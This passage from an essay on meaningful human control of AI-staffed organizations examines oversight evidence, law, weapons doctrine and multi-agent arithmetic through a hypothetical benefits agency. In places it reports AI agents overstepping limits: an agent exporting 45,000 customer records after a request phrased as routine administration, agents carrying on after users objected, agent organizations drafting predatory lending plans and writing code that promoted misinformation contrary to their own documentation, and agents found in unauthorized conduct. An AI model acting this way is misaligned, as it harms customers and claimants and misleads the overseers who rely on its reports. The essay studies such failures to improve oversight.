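- Explicit links connect what the AI agents do to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

These are easier to check than whether control is "meaningful". The director would fail the third, because she accepts blame for her agents' refusals but has to wait 60 working days for the supplier to change their criteria. The first addresses whose reasons count, since designers have to identify the relevant people and their reasons before they can draw the boundaries. In one of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' cases, an employer uses software to score recorded job interviews, aiming to save money and make its workforce more diverse. The software learned from interviews with current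 employees and their performance ratings, so it may favour applicants who resemble them. The designers would have to find out how much of the saving the employer would give up for more diversity. Writing the answer down lets other people inspect and dispute it, but it is still the employer's answer, and the applicants might give a different one.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) draws nine principles from work on weapons, vehicles, healthcare and related ideas about control, and combines them in a general diagram of who can influence a system. The user and the technology are at the centre, with designers and trainers further out, and regulators and society beyond them. It also shows how corrections reach the system, through deliberate updates from outside or through what the user and the software learn from experience. For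 the benefits agency, such a diagram would show whether the minister's change has to go through the supplier, the staff or both.

Calvert thinks the standard's breadth, which critics treated as a weakness, is a strength because it lets the standard cover many kinds of system. He makes good progress in specifying who the humans are and what they can control. But he concedes that tracking is "more difficult to capture" in the framework, and that someone still has to define and validate the reasons each system should track.

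Researchers have also begun to test for meaningful human control. *CARE Drive* (2026) tests whether the driving decisions of a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, respond systematically to explicit human reasons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how people behave in partially automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Work like this answers the complaint that nobody could test for the standard, but people still have to choose the reasons to test against. If the agency tested all four policies this way, each system could pass against the reasons of the person who wanted it.

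### The American objection

In the United Nations debate on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the United States has objected to the word "control". Masoud Zamani, an international lawyer, discusses the US position in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The United States argued that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". It also held that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and that computers might perform some functions better than people.

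This objection is fair against a rule that a person must approve every attack or every refusal of a benefit. It is much weaker against tracking and tracing, which set no fixed level of human involvement and sometimes favour more automation. The American military's own phrase, which Davidovic quotes, is "appropriate human judgement", and "appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful".

Other states have become more specific. According to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, which Zamani summarizes, the elements they consider necessary include adequate information about the weapon and its context, and the power to limit its targets, area and duration, change its objectives and switch it off. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal requirements with technical ones and overlooks differences between weapons. Some munitions, for example, can't return once activated. He concludes that meaningful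 human control works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a rule for decisions in battle. That limitation is serious for a soldier but matters less for a benefits director, whose work is mostly design and review.

The Americans are right that "control" can describe a problem poorly. Agents that misread medical letters, for example, need to become more accurate. But "control" is the right word when the legislature can no longer change what the agency pursues.

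### The comparison with reasonable care

Lawyers often work with standards that don't settle cases in advance. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, people generally have to take reasonable care not to injure others, and courts work out what this means one case at a time. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the court decided that an entire industry's usual practice could fall short of reasonable care. After the ruling, tug owners had a clearer idea of what the standard required of them.

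Courts or regulators could make meaningful human control more precise by settling questions of degree as cases reach them, such as how reliably agents must track a change of purpose and how much a director must understand about the agents. But someone would need the right to bring those cases, and the process would be slow compared with how fast AI agents change.

The comparison with negligence is less helpful for deciding whose reasons count. In a negligence case, the court usually knows who was hurt and who they blame, and mainly has to decide whether the care was good enough. The minister, the caseworker, the claimant and the taxpayer would each have a different complaint against the example agency, and a system that satisfied one of them could fail another. The law has to settle whose decision prevails before a judge can say how closely the agents must follow the relevant reasons.

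The vagueness objection still applies to tracking, which remains incomplete until someone specifies who may set an organization's purpose and how far other people's interests limit that power. The other parts of the objection can be answered, because clear definitions deal with the ambiguous words and the American argument applies mainly to a cruder form of the standard.

Other standards require some of the same choices. A regulator that judged the agency by its outcomes would have to decide whether 30 wrong refusals and 130 wrong payments are better than 20 wrong refusals and 320 wrong payments, and a numerical target would only make that decision harder to see. Answerability, the duty to explain and justify what was done, has the same difficulty. Kozlovski imagines a doctor whose software recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons would equally have supported giving it to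 another. The doctor can't justify the choice by citing the first patient's age, because other facts favour the second. An official who has to give a claimant reasons for refusing a doubtful claim may be in a similar position.

Standards that rely on an outside judge have an advantage here. If a claimant can take his refusal to a tribunal, or the agency has to account to an audit office, someone is already responsible for settling the dispute. The tribunal still needs some idea of what makes a refusal wrong, and two tribunals might read the same conflicting medical letters differently, but each would have the authority to decide the case, which the tracking condition gives to no one.

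## The objection that the standard asks more than people can do

Authority over a decision means little to someone who has no time to look at it. The example agency's 20 people work seven hours a day, which gives them 140 hours for the day's 10,000 claims. If they did nothing else, they would have about 50 seconds for each. Reading a claim properly, with its medical letters and work history, might take six minutes. At that rate, the day's claims would take 1,000 hours, and the agency would need about 143 people, roughly seven times as many as it has.

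Checking only the refusals would take less time. All 100 errors are among them, and 2,000 reviews of six minutes take 200 hours, a day's work for about 29 people. The agency could perhaps find the money for nine more. Other organizations do not have that option. The agents on Anthropic's internal platform made more than a billion decisions in August. Most of these were presumably much smaller than a benefits claim, but checking them at even 50 seconds each would have taken about 95,000 full-time staff.

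Critics conclude that no organization that uses agents on a large scale can achieve meaningful human control. They also argue that even if the agency hired all 143 people, reviewers would still miss many errors and add some of their own.

### What reviewers achieve when they have time

Suppose the 143 reviewers catch 60 of the 100 wrong refusals but also mistakenly reverse 2 percent of the 9,900 correct decisions. That adds 198 new errors to the 40 they missed, so the agency ends the day with 238 errors instead of 100. Because the agents are right 99 percent of the time, even careful reviewers have far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. To break even, they would have to reverse no more than about 0.6 percent of the correct decisions. If they read only the refusals and were equally accurate, they would miss 40 errors and make 38, leaving 78.

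Those rates are invented, but there is evidence that real reviewers have both weaknesses. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that called for such oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches worked. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click a button. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did depart from the advice of risk-scoring software, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing.

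Part of the trouble is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. It persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Explaining how the software reached its answer can increase people's trust in wrong answers. Green's evidence mostly concerns older programs that gave an official a single score or match to consider, and it is mixed. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

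A larger experiment tested whether a warning helps. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one job or loan applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed its advice as readily as the second group followed the fair program's. The fair program reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because people also overrode it to suit their own preferences.

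The European Commission's EU Policy Lab summarized the work in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The study's design weakens that conclusion a little, because participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory programs were more accurate on the researchers' data (about 91 percent against 85). Some participants may therefore have followed the advice for the money. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, which fits this reading.

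Tests with AI agents have been much smaller. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the closest to the agency's problem, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that nothing on the screen revealed. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect and misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their final accuracy.

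Volunteers in a laboratory may not behave like staff who read the same kind of file for years. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experiments in this field for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Experience could help the agency's staff, but Baum and colleagues point out that attention drifts over long periods of monitoring and that anomalies come to look familiar.

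Expertise doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials in which doctors used AI. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with AI scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, AI improved their diagnoses. But doctors with AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone in either of the later trials. These doctors were using advice rather than supervising a system, so the trials are better evidence about whether adding a person improves decisions than about whether that person would notice a failure.

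### Review under pressure to produce more

Outside the laboratory, reviewers also have to keep up with the volume of work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 through 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Not all of that rise was due to AI, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that adopting and using it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

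The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. Because the total had grown so much, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

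By the available measures, quality didn't suffer. Developers had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and the share that went into the product stayed roughly level. Human review may never have caught much that the machines would miss. Or the measures may be too coarse, since they don't count defects that users find later or code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slower one. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

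Other organizations show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of it. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated that gap. But for people who operated fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. These operators resemble the human staff of an AI-staffed organization more closely than an engineer with one assistant does.

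### Blame without control

An overseer who can't keep up may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system protects the system and the organization behind it by absorbing the blame for its failure, even though that person had little control over what happened.

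Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief went on television and blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the software. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, who could have investigated more carefully. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the officers had not chosen to buy it.

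If the example agency's 20 employees split the decisions equally, each signs 100 refusals a day, five of them wrong. In a year of 220 working days, that is 1,100 people wrongly refused per employee. They have 50 seconds for each file and no say in how the agents work. The director still has a reason to keep them signing, because a human signature makes the system look safer to the public and gives the director someone else to blame.

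Unlike a responsibility gap, a crumple zone makes it look as if someone can fairly be held responsible. The tracing condition partly protects against this, because an employee who isn't in a position to understand the agents doesn't satisfy it, whatever she has signed.

### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Software that decides who is eligible for public benefits counts as high-risk. An amending law postponed these duties, which will now apply to such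 software from 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to confirm each output, though for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. For a benefits agency, its most doubtful demand concerns automation bias, because an overseer who knows that people defer to machines can still defer to them.

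The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a test closer to the kind of review that would take so much time by the arithmetic above. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't specify how many minutes of review make involvement meaningful. Under the British data protection regulator's guidance on the earlier law, which Green quotes, the rules on automation still applied to a decision that had only a human "rubberstamp".

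On that view, 50 seconds per claim would probably not be enough for the agency. But failing the test does not by itself make a decision unlawful. The agency would have to tell claimants about such decisions and give them safeguards, including a way to appeal to a person. Because its decisions use health data, it would also need the claimants' explicit consent or a suitable legal basis. A legislature can therefore authorize agents to decide these claims without paying for 143 reviewers.

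### Control without review of each decision

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. He distinguishes this from institutional governance of algorithms, which he favours. His evidence is therefore a strong argument against having a person review every claim, but neither tracking nor tracing requires that. Defenders of the standard can even use his findings, because removing the reviewers who turned 100 errors into 238 would make the agency more responsive to claimants' illnesses and so improve tracking.

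A few kinds of action still need a person's approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, describes a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had gone. The agency could require approval for bulk exports but not for refusals, because bulk exports are rare and irreversible. Approval works only if the agent obeys, though. Among the less autonomous systems in the study, the most common failure to intervene was an agent carrying on, or going further, after the user had objected. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether her interventions work.

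War is a harder test of this reply, because a mistake can kill someone before anybody reviews it. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that even in war, control doesn't require live human input. He argues that "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch, can be permissible. He points out that requiring control over each individual attack would rule out missile defences that armies already use and that often have to fire too quickly for a person to take part.

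Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in their fields. She can also set it to switch off after an hour and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Each limit excludes some outcomes she doesn't want. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control depends on people being in the policy loop.

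He also argues that a person who approves every decision can have less control than this commander. Software that recommends targets leaves the final choice to a human, but she may defer to the software so regularly that her judgment no longer matters. Wood calls such a system "will-offloading", in contrast to a "will-extending" weapon, which carries out a plan someone has thought through. An employee who approves 500 claims a day at 50 seconds each risks offloading her will in the same way.

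The argument only partly carries over to the agency. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. His defence therefore wouldn't cover agents that rewrite their own instructions or, like HurumoAI's, build up memories. A weapon's mission also has a fixed area and an end, whereas benefits agents handle whatever claims arrive, every day, for years.

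Wood's idea of control is also weaker than the standard examined here. He says that a thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit is under his control even though it can't respond to the fact that a cold room will make a visiting colleague ill. If the colleague suffers, Wood has been forgetful but hasn't lost control. By the same reasoning, agents that keep refusing carers because the director forgot to pass on the new law would still be under her control, even though they would fail the tracking condition and the legislature would have good reason to complain. Wood shows that control doesn't require live review, but showing that an organization responds to the right reasons takes further evidence.

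### The understanding that tracing requires

Wood insists that launching a weapon isn't enough and that "competence is key". The commander has to know about the bulldozers. The tracing condition requires the agency's director to be competent in the same way, and here the objection still partly applies. She no longer needs anyone to read 10,000 claims a day, but she has to know which claims her agents get wrong, and she learns this largely from people with the weaknesses found in the experiments.

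Suppose three of her staff read 200 randomly chosen refusals a day, which takes 20 hours at six minutes each. On average, ten of the 200 are wrong. If the staff are as good as the invented reviewers above, they find six of the ten and wrongly object to about four sound refusals. They report ten errors, and the director concludes that 5 percent of refusals are wrong. Her figure is correct, but four of the ten reported cases are not errors, and the four real errors her staff missed may all be of one kind, such as claims with medical letters in a foreign language. She could be confident and correct about the error rate but still misunderstand what her agents do.

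She can test for this by slipping files whose correct answer she already knows into the sample. If her staff repeatedly approve wrong refusals that involve foreign letters, she knows that neither the agents nor the checkers are reliable in those cases. Green makes the broader demand that an agency produce evidence that its form of human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Planting files takes little effort, but it reveals only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

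Keeping this knowledge up to date is harder. Software developers review one another's code partly to learn how it works, as He and colleagues note. At the company they studied, the volume of code had tripled, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. The steady rate of undone changes doesn't measure how well people still understood the product. In the benefits agency, staff who once decided claims themselves will retire, and their successors may never have decided one. Each new version of the agents may also get different claims wrong. The director can manage with 20 hours of reading a day instead of 1,000 only if the readers can decide a difficult claim on their own.

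## The objection that the standard was built for single operators

Philosophers developed the idea of meaningful human control using cases in which one person uses one machine, such as a commander with a weapon or a driver with a car. In an AI-staffed organization, hundreds of agents pass work to one another, and the outcome for a claimant depends on all of them. Someone could control each agent without controlling the organization as a whole.

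### Five agents within their limits

Suppose five checking agents review every claim in the example agency. Each checks one condition, such as identity or medical evidence, and any of them can refuse the claim. Of the day's 10,000 claims, 8,100 are valid, of which the agency approves 8,000 and wrongly refuses 100. The minister allows the agency as a whole to wrongly refuse at most 1 percent of valid claims, or 81 a day. The staff allow each checking agent to wrongly refuse 0.5 percent, and each wrongly refuses only 0.25 percent.

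A valid claim gets through only if all five agents pass it. If their errors are independent of one another, the share that gets through is

0.9975 × 0.9975 × 0.9975 × 0.9975 × 0.9975 ≈ 0.9876

The agency therefore wrongly refuses 1.24 percent of valid claims, or about 100 of the 8,100. Each agent accounts for about 20 of these, half its limit of 40. No agent breaks its limit, but the agency exceeds the minister's ceiling by about 20 people a day. If every agent reached its limit, the agency would wrongly refuse about 200.

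The result depends on how much the agents' errors overlap. If all five wrongly refused the same claims, the total would be only about 20. Independent errors are close to the worst case, in which no two agents wrongly refuse the same claim and the total is 1.25 percent of claims.

The staff could lower each agent's limit to 0.2 percent, which would keep the total just under 1 percent. But if the agency then added a sixth checking agent with the same limit, the total could reach 1.19 percent. The right limit for one agent depends on how many others there are, so someone has to recalculate it whenever the arrangement changes. An agency can also stay under its ceiling even though one agent exceeds its limit. If four agents wrongly refused 0.05 percent each and the fifth refused 0.7 percent, the total would be about 0.9 percent.

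Tracking must be judged across the whole arrangement rather than agent by agent, and this agency fails to track the minister's ceiling. The objection is a good one against an agency that tests each agent separately and treats five good results as proof that the whole is under control.

### Many hands

Suppose that five officials each supervise one checking agent. Each understands her own agent and accepts responsibility for its 20 wrong refusals a day, so the tracing condition holds for every agent. But it is less clear that anyone is responsible for exceeding the ceiling. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

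Thompson thought individuals could still be responsible. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole body, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether she could have acted otherwise. He developed this approach in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), where he argues that people let officials off too easily. One familiar excuse is that the harm would have happened anyway. With five checking agents, no official can say this, because if any one agent had made no errors, the agency would have wrongly refused just under 81 people a day, which is below the ceiling. With six agents as good as these, the agency wrongly refuses about 121 people a day, and removing any one agent's errors still leaves about 100. Each of the six officials can then truthfully say that the agency would have broken the ceiling even without her agent's errors.

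If that excuse works for one official, it works for all six, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause even when other causes were already enough, provided the act would have been needed if they had not been. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive who didn't foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

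Even so, he thinks tracing individual faults has a limit, because the harm an organization does can exceed anything its members did wrong. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that it is "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in this way. The agency's case supports their reply, because someone made an arithmetic mistake in giving five agents a limit of 0.5 percent each under a combined ceiling of 1 percent, and it should be possible to find out who.

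Organizations would do better to appoint named overseers, as Thompson proposes, to monitor their structure and change it, or recommend changes, before it does harm. If the overseers neglect this, it is clear who is to blame, however many other people contributed to the failure. Overseers need to be independent of the people they watch and to know in detail what those people do. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, since inside knowledge often comes from friendly colleagues. He also sees the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

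### A decision that none of the agents would make

A group can differ from its members simply because their errors add up. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit found that a group can also reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) recounts Pettit's example of three employees voting on whether to accept a pay sacrifice. A majority agrees that each criterion for the sacrifice is met, yet all three employees would vote against the sacrifice.

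The same thing could happen to a claimant. Suppose three agents assess a claim that the agency should approve only if the claimant is too ill to work, the illness will last and his income is low.

| | Too ill to work? | Will it last? | Low income? | Approve the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

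If the agents vote on the claim, they refuse it unanimously. If they instead vote on each condition and the agency applies the rule to the results, the agency approves it. When a rule requires only one of several conditions, the same procedure makes an agency stricter. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit describes three judges who must order a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the last accepts neither. Two of the three would order a retrial, but voting on each ground separately would deny it, because a majority rejects each one.

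In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a group must answer several logically connected questions, using a procedure that accepts any consistent set of opinions from its members, counts the members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, based only on how the members answered that question. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent. The group must give up at least one of these requirements, and groups often have good reason to keep their answers consistent. An agency that voted on everything in the table would have to tell the claimant that he meets all three conditions and that it is refusing him. According to *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit thinks certain groups face overwhelming pressure to be rational as groups, even when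 that commits them to views their members reject.

List and Pettit take such results to show that a group can be an agent in its own right. Flanagan (2017) rejects their argument and concludes that group agency, unlike an individual's, is not rational. The minister doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view an auditor who interviewed agents A, B and C separately would wrongly predict a refusal if the agency votes by condition. The procedure for combining the agents' answers determines the outcome, so whoever chose it has more control than someone who supervises one agent. This helps human direction, provided that a person chose the procedure and knows what it does.

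### What happens when agents work together

The argument so far rests on arithmetic and logic, and it would apply equally to a panel of clerks. Real agents might correct one another's mistakes or make them worse. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with organizations of agents running on the same model, using the same 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results concern its Claude Opus 4.1. They scored each piece of work on how well it served the business goal and on ethics, which they defined as how well it followed the published principles Anthropic trains Claude on.

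In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits from lending, and its data showed that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most money through late fees and refinancing. A single agent refused to help target them and suggested a fairer plan, which scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. In the organization, agents with jobs such as research director and web search intern emailed one another until a communication director wrote up the result. The organization proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and preparing documents the bank could use to defend this to regulators. This proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

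Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations for ethics on the seven-point scale. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, but 2.27 points remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client asked. Language models did the scoring, which could have biased it, so the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the organizations 0.38.

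The emails suggest why. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did it without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored them and then stopped emailing them. Reviewers were little help in the software tasks, where they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

One of those tasks shows how an organization can state a purpose and do the opposite. The agents had to build a system that recommended 50 news articles, getting as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5 percent. In one run, an agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another agent wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the recommendations. A manager who read only the documentation would have thought the system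 was tracking her purpose. The single agent's system in the paired run was also far over the limit, at 20 percent, but its code penalized misinformation, as its documentation said.

The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different rules about who could email whom, and found that the ethics gap between single agents and organizations didn't depend strongly on either. A better model helped more than changing the organization's structure. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in the consultancy tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it nearly vanished in a task about treating sepsis on a limited budget. In the news task, both single agents and organizations improved, but the gap stayed at 0.14.

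The pattern doesn't hold for every developer's models either. Single agents and organizations running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both scored poorly on ethics, and organizations running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send properly formatted emails. Shen and colleagues claim only that one agent's good behaviour sometimes fails to carry over to an organization of agents, and their evidence supports that. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap further. The evidence is enough to require testing the organization itself, though not to assume that it will behave worse than its agents. Larger groups need such tests too, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of agents under test had taken part in unauthorized conduct.

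### The normative agenda

If agents lose sight of the wider purpose when they divide up the work, the obvious remedy is to give it to them in writing. Baum and colleagues have worked out the most careful version of this. They observe that a manager who delegates to people relies on their training, on what they pick up about the workplace, and on conversations in which she can check whether they have understood her. She can't rely on any of these with an AI agent, so she has to make her distal reasons explicit before it starts. They call the resulting document a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

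- Purposes, meaning what the agent should pursue and which purpose comes first if two conflict.
- Authorization limits on the actions, tools and data it may use and whom it may deal with.
- Considerations that it should weigh when no rule settles a case, such as a commitment to supervising students.
- Escalation triggers, which tell it when to hand a matter back to a person, for example because the stakes are high or its decisions have begun to drift.

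Their example is the research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. Besides declining too many students' requests, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a good reason to see it. Each forward is defensible, but after half a dozen, confidential work is circulating more widely than she would have agreed to. She may not have written a strict rule about manuscripts because she didn't know she wanted one.

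Baum and colleagues therefore expect the first agenda to be incomplete. The leader writes it, lets the agent work, reviews what the agent did, revises the agenda and repeats the process. In each review, she learns which of her expectations she left out and where the agent had to make choices the agenda didn't cover. The review also gives the people affected, such as the students, a chance to object. Some reviews happen at the end of a working day and others after months, when slow patterns have had time to appear.

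The considerations can't just be a longer list of rules. For instance, the agent is normally allowed to decline requests from journalists, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. So the software has to represent the agenda in a form that allows exceptions, keep records a person can read, and adopt revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet these demands, and that if they don't, high-risk uses should wait.

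They also use the leader's roles to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that we can't tell whose reasons a system tracks when everyone shares those reasons. They reply that a reason enters the agenda through the role of the person who writes it. The leader must protect her students' time because she is their supervisor, and must keep manuscripts confidential because her institution requires it. Even if everyone has some reason to respect confidentiality, the agent tracks it as her obligation. On their view, this makes her the person who must answer for the agent's conduct, even when she is not at fault.

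This works well for the benefits agency while a single director runs it, because she alone is responsible for making sure entitled people get their money and for carrying out even the laws she would have voted against. Roles don't remove every conflict, though. A student may need urgent help on the day the leader owes her funder a report, and the leader still has to choose between them.

### A board and 500 agents

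Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out agents that negotiate with one another, groups of people who share oversight, and cases where an institution is in charge. An agency with a board and 500 agents could involve all three. Baum and colleagues think the control structure could accommodate several people, but that responsibility is harder to extend.

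Suppose a board of three replaces the director: a treasury official, a doctor and a representative of claimants. The board considers telling the agents to approve doubtful claims when the medical evidence is fairly strong. All three members think this would be right only if the budget can cover it, the agents can rank evidence reliably and other claims won't wait longer. The treasury official doubts that the budget can cover it, the doctor doubts that the agents can rank evidence reliably and the representative expects delays. All three would therefore vote against the policy, but each condition has a majority of two to one. If the board writes its agenda by voting on one condition at a time, 500 agents will carry out a policy that the whole board opposes.

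The board can avoid this by voting on the complete agenda after seeing its effects. Baum and colleagues suggest testing drafts in simulation, which here would mean running a past day's claims under the draft and showing the members who would be paid. If they reject the draft, they will have to correct the considerations that led to it, since the agents will otherwise keep weighing them.

An authorization that limits each agent should also limit the total for all agents. If the board lets each of 500 agents make emergency payments of up to $200 a day, it has authorized $100,000 a day, which the members may not have intended. Likewise, someone should have worked out the limits for the five checking agents from the minister's ceiling.

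The considerations must reach every agent, including those with small tasks. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, a manager agent divided the work and wrote the other agents' instructions, and requirements that it left out tended to disappear. A board that gave its agenda only to the manager agents would be relying on them to pass it on. Giving all 500 agents the full text would help, but the board would have to check decisions as well as instructions, because the news recommender had the right goal in its documentation and still did the opposite.

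An escalation trigger inside one checking agent can't detect that the agency has passed 81 wrong refusals, because that agent sees only its own 20. The daily sample of 200 refusals covers the work of all five agents, so it can detect this, but only slowly. The sample would contain about eight wrong refusals on average at the ceiling, and ten at the actual rate. Chance alone easily produces a difference of two. After 20 working days, the totals would be about 164 and 200, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

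Finding the cause then requires records that connect the agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a mortgage lender whose agents separately assess credit, income and property before another agent decides. Each agent keeps its own log and meets its record-keeping requirements, yet investigators struggle to reconstruct how one agent's conclusion led to the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a record that joins each agent's log to the messages between them, and adds that governance has to cover the medium they share, such as a file system or a marketplace. Because 500 agents form 124,750 possible pairs, restricting which agents may message each other would make the records much easier to follow, though it did little to improve the agents' conduct in Shen and colleagues' consultancies.

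The reply from roles only partly extends to a board. The treasury official's role gives her a reason to press for savings, and the representative's role gives her a reason to resist them. Their roles explain why both reasons count but not which one prevails. The rules that set up the board can settle which prevails, because they make a valid resolution the board's decision even for members who voted against it. The agents can then track the board's reasons as they would track a director's, so in this respect an institution can direct agents as well as a person can.

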